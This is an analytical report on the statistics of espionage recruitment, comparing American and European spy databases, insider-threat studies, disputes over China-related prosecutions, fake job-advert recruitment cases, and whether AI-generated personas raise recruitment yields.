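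Volunteers outnumber recruits in every period, though only slightly in the first. Foreign services recruited 57 of these people in 69 years, or fewer than one a year. That is the minimum number of American citizens they recruited. The other 30 recruits agreed to help a friend or relative. Since 1980, about four in ten recruits have been drawn in this way, so an insider's first contact with a foreign service may well be someone she already trusts.

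Herbig calls the share of exposed spies who passed information a success rate. The rate excludes people who turned down an approach. It dropped in the 1980s because many young enlisted servicemen tried to sell secrets for quick money and usually failed.

### Spies who began after 1990

The most recent group is the most relevant to present-day employers. Sixty-eight per cent of its members received no payment, partly because some who wanted money were arrested before they got any. But even if none of the 28% whom the authorities intercepted had been paid, more than half of those who did deliver something were not paid for it. Money was a motive for 28% of the group, down from 45% in the 1980s group, and divided loyalties came second at 22%. The share motivated by money is almost the same as the share of West German sources who, by the HV A's count, had agreed for material reasons, but this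 is probably a coincidence because the two counts have so little in common.

Forty-four per cent held no current security clearance when they began. Some relied on an accomplice with access, some stole papers or had kept them from an earlier job, and some used what they remembered. Others passed on information that had never been classified, such as details of immigrant communities that a foreign government wanted to watch. The share without a clearance has risen partly because PERSEREC now includes more offences of this last kind. Classic espionage, which means passing controlled national security information to a foreign government, accounts for 95% of the 1980s group but only 78% of the latest one.

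Such percentages change from one edition to the next. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) reported that, of the spies who had begun since 1990, two-thirds were volunteers, 80% were unpaid and 37% had no clearance. In the next edition, nine years later, the figures were 59%, 68% and 44%. In the meantime, new spies had started, older cases had surfaced, and the authorities had begun to prosecute more kinds of conduct.

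The fall in long spying careers, from 37% to 18%, deserves more suspicion than any other trend. Herbig calls it heartening for counter-intelligence. But someone who began spying in 2012 could enter the database only if the authorities exposed him within about three years, so he could not count as a long-serving spy. The most successful spies of the latest group are therefore the most likely to be missing. Ahmad Abouammo, the Twitter manager who accepted a watch from a Saudi official in December 2014, started early enough to belong in that group, but the FBI did not arrest him until 2019, four years after the data end. Some of the decline may be real, but it would take another decade or two of arrests to find out how much.

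### Convicted spies in Europe

European governments had no comparable database until Michael Jonsson and Jakob Gustafsson built one at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. It covers 62 people in publicly known cases from 2010 to 2021, 42 of whom had been convicted of espionage. Jonsson called this the tip of an iceberg, according to the Swedish Defence Research Agency (2022). His later article, *Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024), finds that the convicted Europeans, like the Americans, were overwhelmingly male and middle-aged, and that most worked outside defence and intelligence agencies. Russia was by far the main instigator in the European cases, but it accounts for only 12% of the recipients in PERSEREC's latest US group.

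The agency published a larger study in 2026, on 70 people convicted in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that 47 of the cases involved Russia, that the average age was 48 and that more than half of the spies received money. China came second with six, according to Nordic Defence Sector, and a third of the people had worked with someone else, such as a partner or colleague. The researchers found no cases of an intelligence service blackmailing someone over drink or drugs. This is a reason to doubt the old advice that such problems matter mainly because they expose people to blackmail.

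Convictions in the European data are surprisingly concentrated in four countries. Nearly two-thirds of the incidents in the 2010–2021 figures occurred in the Baltic states and Poland, according to the Polish research institute PISM. These countries have about a tenth of the EU's population. Estonia alone, with about 1.3 million people, had convicted 20 Russian spies between 2009 and late 2019, according to ICDS's *Russia's Espionage in Estonia* (2019). At the same rate per head, Germany would have convicted nearly 1,300.

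ICDS, an Estonian think tank, attributes Estonia's success in exposing spies to suitable laws, skilled investigators and a willingness to use both, though Russia probably also spies more intensively on Estonia, which borders it and has a large Russian-speaking minority. *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin’s spies* describes how Estonia decided to pursue spies aggressively and publicise their trials, while other countries used to deal with such cases quietly. Even in Estonia, catching a spy can take a long time. Viacheslav Morozov, a professor of political theory there, had spied for Russia for 14 years before the authorities caught him (Fitzwilliam, 2024).

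Lists of convictions leave out operations like the Dutch high-technology network of 2020, in which nobody stood trial. They can also overrepresent people whom a service regards as expendable. Elina Elveborg Lindskog, who led the 2026 study, told Nordic Defence Sector that the instigator does not care whether some of these people get caught. Many are asked only to photograph buildings or military transports. A separate dataset, *Russia's low-level agents*, lists 145 such people for 2022–2025, twice as many as the Swedish study lists for 17 years. Their average age is in the mid-thirties. Few of them would be useful for stealing a chip design. If police arrest more of them each year, the typical convicted spy will look younger and less skilled, even if services still recruit engineers in the same way.

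### Company insiders and economic espionage

Spies are only a small part of the insiders who harm their employers. The Insider Data Collection Study, published in 2013 by the British security agency CPNI, covered about 120 cases from British organisations. Some 76% of the insiders started on their own initiative and 6% took the job intending to misuse it, which leaves at most 18% who were recruited by an outsider. PERSEREC's categories of volunteers and recruits do not separate out people who took the job intending to misuse it, so the British figure is one of the few estimates of how common such people are.

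The 18% can't be compared with Herbig's 41% because CPNI counted any deliberate misuse of access, including fraud. In a later paper on computer misuse, CPNI sorted its cases into help with hacking, removal of sensitive information, illegal lookups and corrupted processes, sabotage, and fraud. Fraud, unlike spying, doesn't require an outside party, so including more fraud cases lowers the share of recruits even when their number stays the same.

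The same caution applies to the American corpus from Carnegie Mellon University, in which outsiders recruited or induced 14.0% of the insiders. The corpus covers cases of fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property and misuse, mostly from federal criminal courts. It excludes cases that were dismissed or settled, including those where a company settled with a departing engineer to avoid making a theft public.

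Insiders can also work with outsiders who did not recruit them. In the corpus, 238 insiders worked with at least one outsider, but outsiders or competitors recruited no more than 186. At least 52 therefore worked with an outsider but have no record of being recruited by one. Some presumably sought a buyer or an accomplice, as Ames did. Only 51 of roughly 1,100 insiders showed signs of being disgruntled, and 34 of those committed sabotage. The true number of disgruntled insiders is probably higher, because court papers may not mention a grudge unless it helps to prove the crime. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that most insiders who steal information are visibly angry.

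The most quoted list of economic espionage cases is kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By 2023 it contained 224 publicly reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Nearly half of the incidents involved hacking, so much of the list is unrelated to recruiting insiders. The people involved were not Chinese in only about a tenth of the incidents, and these were usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. CSIS leaves out attempts to smuggle controlled goods, spying on American firms inside China, and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits.

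*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, identifies 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. That is 22 times the size of PERSEREC's latest group, although the periods largely overlap. Nowrasteh counts foreigners as well as citizens, commercial as well as state espionage, and espionage-related crimes. Neither count is mistaken, but the smaller list is the one needed to find out how many Americans betrayed government secrets, while the larger might be more useful for deciding visa policy.

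| List | What it counts | Size | Missing or excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSEREC, 2017 | US citizens who began spying in 1947–2015 | 209 people | Foreign nationals |
| Swedish Defence Research Agency, 2026 | People convicted in Europe, 2008–2024 | 70 people | Networks broken up without a trial |
| CPNI, 2013 | Deliberate misuse of access in Britain | About 120 cases | Insiders who refused an approach |
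| Carnegie Mellon University | Malicious insiders in US court cases | About 1,100 people | Dismissed and settled cases |
| CSIS, 2023 | Reported Chinese espionage against the US since 2000 | 224 incidents | Smuggling, lawsuits, spying inside China |
| Nowrasteh | Identified spies on US soil, 1990–2019 | 1,485 people | Spies who acted abroad |

None of these lists records refusals, so none can give the yield of an approach.

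### Volunteers may be easier to catch

Recruits and volunteers were probably not equally likely to be exposed, so the databases are not a reliable guide to what share of spies are recruits. A volunteer has to find a foreign intelligence service and make contact, often with no training, and the obvious place to go is an embassy. Herbig notes that the FBI watches the entrances of the most likely embassies and tries to tap their telephones, as the press has widely reported. Yet among volunteers whose first step is known, about half of those who began before 1980 contacted an embassy, as did 62% of those who began in the 1980s and 45% of those who began later.

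Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a Washington firm that transcribed classified hearings, called the Soviet military office in 1985 to say he was coming. The FBI saw him arrive. Its agents then called him, posing as Soviets, and he told them he had already handed over more than 40 sample pages and wanted $5,000. A recruit doesn't need to visit an embassy, because the intelligence officer approaches them, and may do it in another country or use a consultancy as cover.

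Suppose that 100 people start to spy, 60 of them recruits and 40 volunteers. The authorities catch 20% of the recruits and 45% of the volunteers, so 12 recruits and 18 volunteers end up in a database. Recruits make up 40% of the database but 60% of the spies. The general rule is

true ratio of recruits to volunteers = ratio in the database × (chance of catching a volunteer ÷ chance of catching a recruit)

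The next table applies the rule to PERSEREC's latest group, which has 27 recruits and 39 volunteers. The detection ratios are invented because nobody knows the real ratio.

| A volunteer's chance of being caught, compared with a recruit's | Implied true share of recruits |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 26% |
| The same | 41% |
| Twice as high | 58% |
| Three times as high | 68% |
| Five times as high | 78% |

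A fairly small difference in the chance of being caught would reverse the result. If volunteers were more than about 1.44 times as likely to be caught as recruits, recruits would be the majority overall.

Undercover operations add another distortion, because they can put someone in the database without any foreign service being involved. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer who left Lockheed unhappy with his retirement terms, kept documents on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programmes and offered them for $100,000 to undercover FBI agents. Brian Orr, a computer engineer who had worked at an Air Force laboratory, sold two thumb drives of data for $5,000 to an undercover agent who he thought represented China. It is reasonable to count both men, since they were willing to spy, but the database leaves out equally willing people who were waiting to be approached and never were.

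Herbig's table can be used to estimate how much this could matter. In the latest group, the authorities intercepted 19 people before they passed anything. In the extreme case where all 19 were volunteers, 20 volunteers and 27 recruits remain, so recruits make up 57% of those who may have delivered information. The same calculation gives 60% for the 1980s and 54% for the earliest group. The real shares are lower, since some recruits were surely intercepted too. Even so, volunteers may outnumber recruits in the headline figures largely because those figures include people who never gave a foreign service anything.

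Recruits are easier to catch in some ways. A recruit has an officer, and perhaps a courier, whom counter-intelligence can follow. A defector who brings out a service's files may expose its recruits by name, while a careful volunteer can withhold his identity. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until 2001, never told the Russians who he was. People recruited by friends or relatives are especially exposed, because one arrest leads to the next. When the FBI caught John Walker, who had volunteered, it soon caught the son, brother and friend he had recruited, so one lucky break exposed one volunteer and three recruits. These effects work against the embassy effect, and there is no good way to measure either. PERSEREC's 41% is probably best read as showing that volunteering and being recruited are both common. The data cannot support the argument that firms should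 worry more about volunteers than about approaches.

### The dispute over Chinese defendants

A database compiled from prosecutions also reflects whom the authorities decide to investigate. These decisions have been most controversial in American cases about China, where critics say investigators suspect people because of their ancestry.

In a 2018 study in the *Cardozo Law Review*, the law professor Andrew Kim examined a sample of 187 people charged between 1997 and 2015 under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets. He judged their heritage mainly by their names. People of Chinese heritage rose from 17% of defendants before 2009 to 52% afterwards. About 21% of the Asian defendants were never proved guilty of spying or any other serious crime, compared with 11% of those with Western names. Among those convicted, the average sentence was 22 months for Asian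 defendants and 11 months for those with Western names.

The first of these findings, the increase in Chinese defendants, is the weakest evidence of bias, because it could mean either that China had started to steal more or that prosecutors had started to look harder at Chinese scientists. The difference in outcomes is stronger evidence. If investigators required the same evidence against everyone, roughly the same share of each group should turn out to be guilty. A higher rate of failed cases in one group suggests that they charged its members on weaker evidence.

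There are innocent explanations for the gap, but they also need evidence. Herbig explains that prosecutors sometimes accept a plea to a minor offence because proving the serious one would reveal secrets in court, so a person convicted only of a false statement has not necessarily been cleared of spying. This would account for Kim's figures only if it happened more often to Asian defendants, which is possible if their cases more often involved a foreign government. A different mix of crimes could also explain the different sentences, since the Act allows up to 15 years for theft meant to benefit a foreign government and up to 10 for ordinary theft of trade secrets. But the mix of crimes does not obviously explain why so many cases collapsed.

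In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* published its findings on the China Initiative, the Justice Department's campaign of 2018–2022. The department had never defined a China Initiative case, so the reporters built their own database from its announcements and court records. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Over time the campaign had shifted towards academics who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations, and many of those cases were dismissed. About a quarter of all defendants had been convicted.

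The low share of convictions does not mean that the other defendants were innocent, since some were hackers in China whom no American court could reach and other cases were still open. The change in the type of case is harder for the government to defend. The campaign was announced as a response to economic espionage, but much of its effort went into grant forms, where a professor could be charged for leaving out a part-time post without having given anyone a trade secret.

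The government defended the China Initiative by pointing to the threat from China. The Justice Department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China. In 2020 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that the bureau was opening a new China-related counter-intelligence case about every ten hours. Officials also argued that Chinese services seek out people with family or professional ties to China, so a fair investigation will involve many people of Chinese heritage. Matthew Olsen, who ended the initiative in February 2022 after a review, said that genuine national security concerns had driven the department's actions. He accepted that grouping the cases under that name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower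 standard to people with ties to China.

The 80% figure is not evidence against the charge of bias, because it is based on the cases prosecutors chose to bring. The argument about whom China's services approach is stronger, and Ji Chaoqun's case supports it. All eight people whose background reports he bought for the Jiangsu branch were born in China or Taiwan. But the argument justifies less than its supporters sometimes claim, because it concerns potential targets, most of whom may refuse.

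Suppose a company has 10,000 engineers, 1,000 of them of Chinese heritage. A Chinese service approaches 400 of those 1,000 and 200 of the other 9,000, and 5% of those approached in each group agree. The FBI, which pays more attention to the first group, catches 10 of the 20 recruits of Chinese heritage but only 2 of the 10 others. Engineers of Chinese heritage are 10% of the staff, but because of who was approached and who was caught, they are 67% of the recruits and 83% of the defendants, even though both groups were equally likely to agree when approached.

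This affects how to read Nowrasteh's finding that a person born abroad was about six times as likely as a native-born American to be identified as a spy in a given year. The ratio correctly describes who was identified, but an employer who took it as a measure of loyalty would make the mistake that the invented company illustrates. She might also miss recruits like the other 10 in that example, 8 of whom are still at work.

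The FBI has not published its figures on how many people it investigated over ties to China, how many of them it cleared without charge, and how strong the evidence was when it opened each case. Both sides could use these figures to test their claims. Until the FBI publishes them, the share of defendants who are Chinese is poor evidence of how many people of Chinese heritage agree to spy, and the gap in outcomes that Kim reports remains the best public reason to think that investigators did not treat everyone alike.

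## Mass approaches through job sites and fake consultancies

Counts of online approaches should include far more refusals than lists of prosecuted spies do, because a security service that finds a fake recruiter's profile may be able to see whom the recruiter contacted, including people who never answered. Several Western services have produced such counts since 2017. The counts run to tens of thousands of people, but only the French one includes how many went further.

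### From job advert to paid report

In *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, issued on 3 June 2026, the domestic security services of the Five Eyes countries allege that Chinese military intelligence finds sources by advertising jobs. The bulletin was their first joint one of its kind, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*.

According to the IC3 bulletin, a recruiter for a fake consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm advertises for a foreign-policy or defence analyst on LinkedIn, Indeed or the freelance site Upwork. The recruiters rank the CVs by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. Any interview is online, and the interviewer may ask about government contacts or, if the applicant is in the military, about a unit, base or ship. The candidate then writes a trial report on a subject such as trade or China's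 relations with another country. The recruiter says the client needs more privileged information for the next report, and at some point the conversation moves to an encrypted messaging app. The recruiter pays between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report and offers more for more sensitive material. The money comes through PayPal, Western Union, cryptocurrency or a similar channel, often from the account of someone the writer has never met.

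Recruiters used to write to people they had picked out. The change to adverts affects any estimate of yield, because applicants already want work or money, and they send in their employment history unasked. Contented engineers who would have deleted a message don't apply, so they aren't counted. The share of applicants who accept a paid task should therefore be much higher than the share of people who accept after a cold message, even if the recruiter is no more persuasive. Nobody, including the recruiter, knows how many suitable people saw the advert and ignored it.

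The trial report is an easy way for recruiters to test who can write, who has access and who will take money without asking many questions. Applicants also give up very little by writing one. *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media* (Aaltola, 2019), a study for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, points out that writing such a report is legal in many Western countries as long as it contains nothing secret. New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) warns in its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* that by the time people realise who is asking, they have often shared information they would otherwise have kept to themselves. This is the gradual commitment that Burkett describes, although NZSIS gives no figure for how often it happens.

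The bulletin mostly lists officials, military personnel, academics, journalists and think-tank staff as being at risk, and hardly concerns engineers. One reason may be that freelance political commentary is ordinary work, so an advert for it looks normal. The nearest equivalents for an engineer are a paid consulting call or a lecture like the one Xu Yanjun arranged for the GE employee. But engineers are not exempt. The Canadian edition of the IC3 bulletin adds that foreign services use the same sites to recruit people in sensitive private-sector and academic jobs, and try to recruit their friends and families too. *Approches malveillantes sur les réseaux sociaux professionnels* (2025), a warning to companies from France's domestic security service, the DGSI, covers malicious approaches on professional networks.

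A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry told The Record that the allegation was "entirely fabricated" and that the Five Eyes themselves ran the world's largest intelligence network. A blanket denial is hard to reconcile with the American court cases described below. But the bulletin names no company, defendant or number of recruits, so outsiders cannot check its claim that military intelligence, rather than another Chinese service, is behind the adverts.

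### What the national counts include

Germany published the first large count in December 2017, when its domestic intelligence service, the BfV, reported attempts to contact more than 10,000 German nationals through LinkedIn and similar sites, according to dpa's *Massive Spionage Chinas über soziale Netzwerke*. A project group had investigated between January and October of that year, and the BfV suspected many more cases. It did not say how many people had replied. The following summer, DW's *China tried to spy on German parliament* (2018) relayed a newspaper report that Chinese agents had offered members of parliament money for "analyses" and invited them to China, again without a figure. DW also reported that China denied the BfV's allegations and asked German officials to speak more responsibly.

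The French figures come from an October 2018 intelligence report that reached *Le Figaro*. According to Bloomberg's *French Are Target of Widespread Spying by Chinese, Figaro Says* (2018), Chinese services had targeted about 4,000 people and compromised several hundred of them. ClearanceJobs' *China Sucks Secrets Out of France via LinkedIn* (2018) reports that hundreds took consulting contracts or sat fake interviews in which they shared classified or commercially sensitive information, one of them in return for a free diving holiday in South-East Asia. On that account, the compromised people had shared information rather than been blackmailed, so the French count covers a late stage of the process. Bloomberg's shorter summary does not specify whether all of them had shared something.

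The two accounts also differ on who the targets were. Bloomberg says 1,700 of them worked in nationwide institutions. The website IntelNews, quoted by Boing Boing (2018), says the same 1,700 held leading posts in French industry and the other 2,300 worked in the public sector. If IntelNews is right, more than two-fifths of the targets worked in business, which would make the French count much more relevant to technology firms than the 2026 bulletin.

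MI5's figures are larger and harder to interpret. In April 2021 it announced that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British nationals over five years. BBC News' *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets* added that many of them had probably engaged with the profiles at first. Civil Service World's *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts* describes the same total as "cases", which would count a person contacted by three fake recruiters three times. A year later, the UK government's press release *New app to counter malicious approaches online* gave the figure of over 10,000 people for "the last year" alone. In the same release, Ken McCallum, then the head of MI5, mentioned over 10,000 approaches without giving a period. It is more likely that somebody reported the five-year total as an annual one than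 that foreign services became five times as active.

In October 2023 McCallum said that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain. BBC News' *MI5 head warns of 'epic scale' of Chinese espionage* calls this double the earlier figure, but the two figures do not show a trend because the earlier one covered every hostile state and the later one only China. MI5 had also spent two years urging people to report suspicious profiles, which raises the number of known approaches even if the true number stays the same.

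| Count | People counted | Period | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 | Over 10,000 nationals, contacted by Chinese services | Investigation ran from January to October 2017 | None |
| France, 2018 | About 4,000 people in the state and business | Not given | Several hundred "compromised" |
| Britain, 2021 | At least 10,000 people or cases, any hostile state | Five years | "A large number" engaged at first |
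| Britain, 2023 | Over 20,000 people, suspected Chinese agents only | Not given | None |

These totals omit unreported approaches and mix very different events. A stranger's connection request that the recipient ignores counts the same as six months of friendly messages.

### Dickson Yeo's fake advert

The fullest public record of what happens after an advert appears comes from the case of an intermediary, Jun Wei Yeo, a doctoral student from Singapore known as Dickson Yeo. When he pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal foreign agent, he and the prosecutors agreed on the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*.

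Yeo was recruited much as he later tried to recruit others. After he gave a talk in Beijing in 2015, people who said they worked for think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four were intelligence operatives. One asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese military. He refused but kept working for the operatives, and he met one of his contacts about 25 times. The operatives wanted "scuttlebutt", their word for inside gossip, first about South-East Asia and later about the United States. At one meeting, an operative asked for non-public information on the US Commerce Department, artificial intelligence and the trade war.

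In 2018, on an operative's instructions, Yeo created a fake consulting company with the same name as a well-known American firm and advertised jobs. He told investigators that he received more than 400 CVs, 90% of them from American military and government staff with security clearances. He passed the interesting ones to his contact. He also looked for people on a professional networking site, whose algorithm began to suggest similar profiles once he had contacted a few. Yeo checked the suggestions almost every day and said it felt almost like an addiction.

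His contacts advised him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children, and whether the target got on well with him. The court document describes three people he recruited.

| Source | How Yeo found him | Problem he confided | What he supplied | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian on the Air Force's F-35B programme | Networking site, about 2015 | Money | A report, and information on Japan's purchase of the aircraft | Not given |
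| Army officer at the Pentagon | Fake job advert | Trauma from tours in Afghanistan | A report on how a withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China | $2,000 or more |
| State Department employee | Networking site, 2018–2019 | Money and dissatisfaction at work | A report on a serving cabinet member | $1,000 or $2,000 |

All three had troubles that Wilder or Shaw would have predicted, but Yeo's instructions told him to look for such people, so the pattern may reflect how he chose them. None of the three is known to have handed over classified material. An operative had promised Yeo more money if he could turn the Army officer into a permanent source, and in November 2019 Yeo flew to the United States, planning to ask the officer for secrets and admit whom he worked for. The authorities stopped him at the airport and later arrested him. A court sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

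The officer had accepted money for a report on a subject he might have discussed in a magazine. He was arrested before the next request, so nobody knows whether he would have agreed to it, reported it or stopped answering.

### Two sources who went further

Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, supplied secrets to Chinese agents. They reached him on LinkedIn in early 2017 through a supposed headhunter, Richard Yang, who introduced him to a Michael Yang of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Mallory's finances made him easy to tempt. The Daily Beast's *Revealed* reports that he had $50,000 of credit-card debt and that his only earnings in three years were the $25,000 his Chinese handlers paid him.

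Mallory travelled to Shanghai in March and April 2017. Michael Yang gave him a phone for secret messages, and Mallory scanned eight classified documents at a FedEx shop near his home. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*, he prepared at least five for transmission and sent at least two. One of the five contained details that could identify people who had helped American intelligence. FBI agents arrested him on 22 June, less than six months after the first contact. His lawyers argued that the documents were worthless and that he had meant to expose the Chinese officers, but a jury convicted him, and in 2019 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

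Mallory told investigators that he had quickly concluded Michael Yang was an intelligence officer. The false identity therefore had to fool him only long enough to start the conversation. Mallory's clearance had lapsed in 2012, and a firm that monitored only its current staff would have missed someone in his position.

A more recent case follows the bulletin's sequence closely. On a freelance work site, Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst, met a client who claimed to represent a geopolitical consultancy. The client, who lived in China, paid him $200 for a first document about lessons from the war in Ukraine. Schultz went on to supply at least 92 sensitive documents over almost two years for about $42,000, an average of under $500 each. In April 2025 a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

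The cases of Mallory and Schultz show that approaches of this kind can obtain protected information within months and for modest sums. As in Bell's case, the number of other people the recruiters approached is unknown.

### Cheap companies

The headhunting firm in Mallory's case, Darren & Associates, was a flimsy fake, but it was good enough to work on Mallory, who had more than twenty years' experience of intelligence work. Its website claimed about forty years in business, while its LinkedIn page gave 2014 as the founding year. The firm listed no telephone number or executives, and its address led to office space in Shanghai that anyone could rent by the hour. A former Russian intelligence officer told The Daily Beast that the Chinese had either been lazy or assumed nobody would check.

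Reporters who write about China have received similar offers. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes two. A "William Harrison" of a Singapore consultancy offered $300 an article plus bonuses, without saying what the articles should be about, and then appeared on WhatsApp with a Hong Kong number and a Chinese name. A "Gregory Thompson" of a supposed New York firm asked for expert comments on a document and sent a link to it. The link looked like ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had used against activists. At least some fake consultants may therefore be more interested in getting people to click a link than in recruiting them. A security service that counts their messages as recruitment attempts will overstate how often recruitment is attempted and understate how often it succeeds.

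ICIJ also reports that in 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, identified dozens of web domains connected to consultancies of this type. A target looking at a single website can't see that one operator runs several apparent firms. Research into shared domains can reveal this, but not how many people applied to the firms. Since a new website costs a few dollars, exposing a network interrupts the operation without making it much more expensive.

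Aaltola better describes what the fake firms do once a person replies. He compared the published German, French and American cases with messages sent to Finnish foreign-policy academics. The first message was a stock request for a short report, with a fee that was generous for the work involved. The client soon asked for information that couldn't be found through Google, and later requests could include photographs of authentic confidential documents. Fairly early on, the recruiter would also suggest an all-expenses-paid trip to China, probably to make a final assessment of the target. By then the recruiter could use the earlier payments for blackmail, though Aaltola thinks recruiters mostly left this implied and stressed how well their "friends" would protect the target.

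Mass messaging is also more likely than a patient friendship like Zacharski's to reach someone who tells the authorities and then continues the conversation on their behalf, because the recruiter contacts more people. Aaltola expects recruiters to respond by screening promising targets carefully, which uses up some of the labour they saved at the start.

He writes that the campaign's effectiveness is hard to evaluate, but also that it has clearly succeeded from the Chinese point of view because it continues. The second claim is too strong. A service may persist with a poor method because it requires few resources, or because officers get credit for activity, as they did in Serov's GRU.

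### The CIA's public invitations

American officials have made the same argument about their own mass outreach. In October 2024 the CIA published instructions in Mandarin, Persian and Korean for contacting it securely, and in May 2025 it released two Mandarin videos aimed at Chinese officials who feared for their careers or resented their leaders. An official told reporters that the videos were getting past Chinese censorship and that the agency would not be making more if they weren't working. The CIA has not published how many people contacted it or how many became sources.

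Unlike a fake job advert, the videos openly come from the CIA and invite volunteers, so anyone who answers knows they are contacting an intelligence service. The videos should therefore draw fewer replies than a fake consultancy, but a larger share of the sincere ones should lead to recruitment. However, the Chinese authorities can also reply, using as many false volunteers as they like.

Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, calls this kind of difficulty a "tradecraft paradox". In a country with intense surveillance, an officer needs to trust a potential agent before risking a meeting, but has little chance to build that trust without safe ways to make contact. During the Cold War, Western services ran only a handful of agents inside Moscow, most of them volunteers. Cunliffe doubts that the internet will help much in Russia and China, whose governments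 restrict what sensitive staff may post and try to secure the databases that a foreign service would want to steal.

China's intelligence services had a great advantage because they had obtained the US government's personnel records in a breach that came to light in the mid-2010s. The records covered people with access to classified information, along with their friends and colleagues, and gave recruiters a far better basis for choosing whom to approach than LinkedIn profiles. Targets also face unequal risks. A Chinese official who contacts the CIA may face execution, while an American who writes a harmless report for a stranger has usually broken no law. Because of these differences, one side's success rate, if anyone published it, would be a poor guide to the other's.

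### Whether AI improves the yield

In a 2026 video, Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's counter-intelligence division, said foreign officers and their proxies now use AI-generated personas and online consulting companies to approach Americans. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary for clients, he warned that fake firms and their messages now often look credible and contain no language errors. This removes one of the few easy warning signs, spelling mistakes, which the Canadian edition of the bulletin still tells people to look for. Rozhavsky also said the targets include source code and manufacturing processes. He gave no figures showing that more people now agree to cooperate.

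The most ambitious forecast is *The Digital Case Officer*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that wants US intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly. It opens with a fictional scenario set in 2028, in which a system called MARA finds a discontented foreign researcher, chats with him for a week under a false identity and then hands him over to a human officer. SCSP expects such systems to hold hundreds of conversations at once, remember every detail and keep up small talk for months.

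SCSP is less consistent about whether a machine can win someone over. It says that persuading a person to betray their country is a psychological process that an algorithm cannot perform, but a few pages later it imagines an AI that reads a target's emotions and becomes a particularly understanding friend. Its conclusions rest on workshops, interviews and published sources, not trials. Its closest evidence is a survey in which more than a third of respondents knew someone whom a chatbot had approached in an online scam, but the survey didn't measure how often those approaches succeeded.

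In the invented campaign used earlier to explain yield, each source cost $34,000. Suppose AI reduces the cost of messages and staff time to nothing. The operator still has to pay 50 people $1,000 each for their reports to get an average of 2.5 sources, so each source costs $20,000, a saving of 41%. If people grow tired of AI-written offers and the reply rate falls to a quarter of its earlier level, the operator can send four times as many messages at no extra cost. The cost per source would stay the same, but employers would see four times as much suspicious mail for each source.

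AI would matter more if it helped the operator decide whom to pay. Doubling the share of writers who hand over protected information, from 5% to 10%, would cut the cost per source from $20,000 to $10,000. SCSP thinks an AI could achieve this by trying different tactics on many people and learning which ones work, which is plausible for the early stages. An operator needs about 430 recipients per version to distinguish a message with a 10% reply rate from one with 5%, by the usual statistical standards. But distinguishing a campaign that produces one source per 2,000 messages from one that produces one per 4,000 takes about 94,000 recipients per version, more than four times the number of people in MI5's 2023 count. An AI that learns from results would therefore soon become very good at getting replies but take far longer to become good at getting secrets, unless it could learn from some earlier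 sign of who will agree.

AI also makes trial reports less useful to recruiters. An applicant can now have a chatbot write a competent overview of Indo-Pacific trade in minutes, and so can the recruiter. The recruiter then learns little from a report based on public sources except that the applicant wants the money, which is a reason to ask for non-public information sooner. People who would have been drawn in gradually through several harmless reports might refuse that earlier request.

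On current evidence, AI has made approaches cheaper, more numerous and harder to recognise, but it is not known whether it has made people more likely to agree to them.

### How far the rate can be bounded

The French figures are the only national count from which a compromise rate can be calculated. If "several hundred" means between 200 and 900, then between 5% and 22.5% of the known targets were compromised. That is very high for mass messaging, given that the officer in the invented example hand-picked 100 people and had a yield of only 2.5%.

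Three things could explain it. The Chinese recruiters may have chosen well, and IntelNews described the targets as carefully selected. French officials may have counted anyone who took a contract or a free trip, in which case a smaller share gave away protected information. Or the services may have missed many of the people who refused. For example, if 400 of the 4,000 were compromised, the observed rate would be 10%. If the services knew about all the compromised people but only 39% of everyone else, which is the highest reporting rate in MITRE's experiment, the true rate would be 4.2%. The true rate could also be higher than the observed one, because people who have sold information have more reason to keep quiet. If the services knew about everyone who refused but only half of the compromised people, the true rate would be 18%.

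At least one of the roughly 400 people who answered Yeo's advert wrote a paid report, which gives a minimum rate of about 0.25%. The real share may be much higher, because the three people in the court document are only examples. The advert gives no rate for classified information, because Yeo never got to ask for any.

These numbers give little basis for estimating success rates elsewhere. If the French range held for the 20,000 people in MI5's count, between 1,000 and 4,500 of them would have been compromised. If one in 4,000 handed over protected information, as in the invented campaign, there would be five. MI5 has published nothing that rules out either figure. None of the counts includes results by profession, so there is no estimate for engineers in particular.

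Better figures probably exist, because investigators can ask an arrested intermediary how many applicants he answered, how many wrote a first report, and how many stopped when he asked for something that was not public. Yeo cooperated and told them how many CVs he had received, the only one of his totals that prosecutors published.

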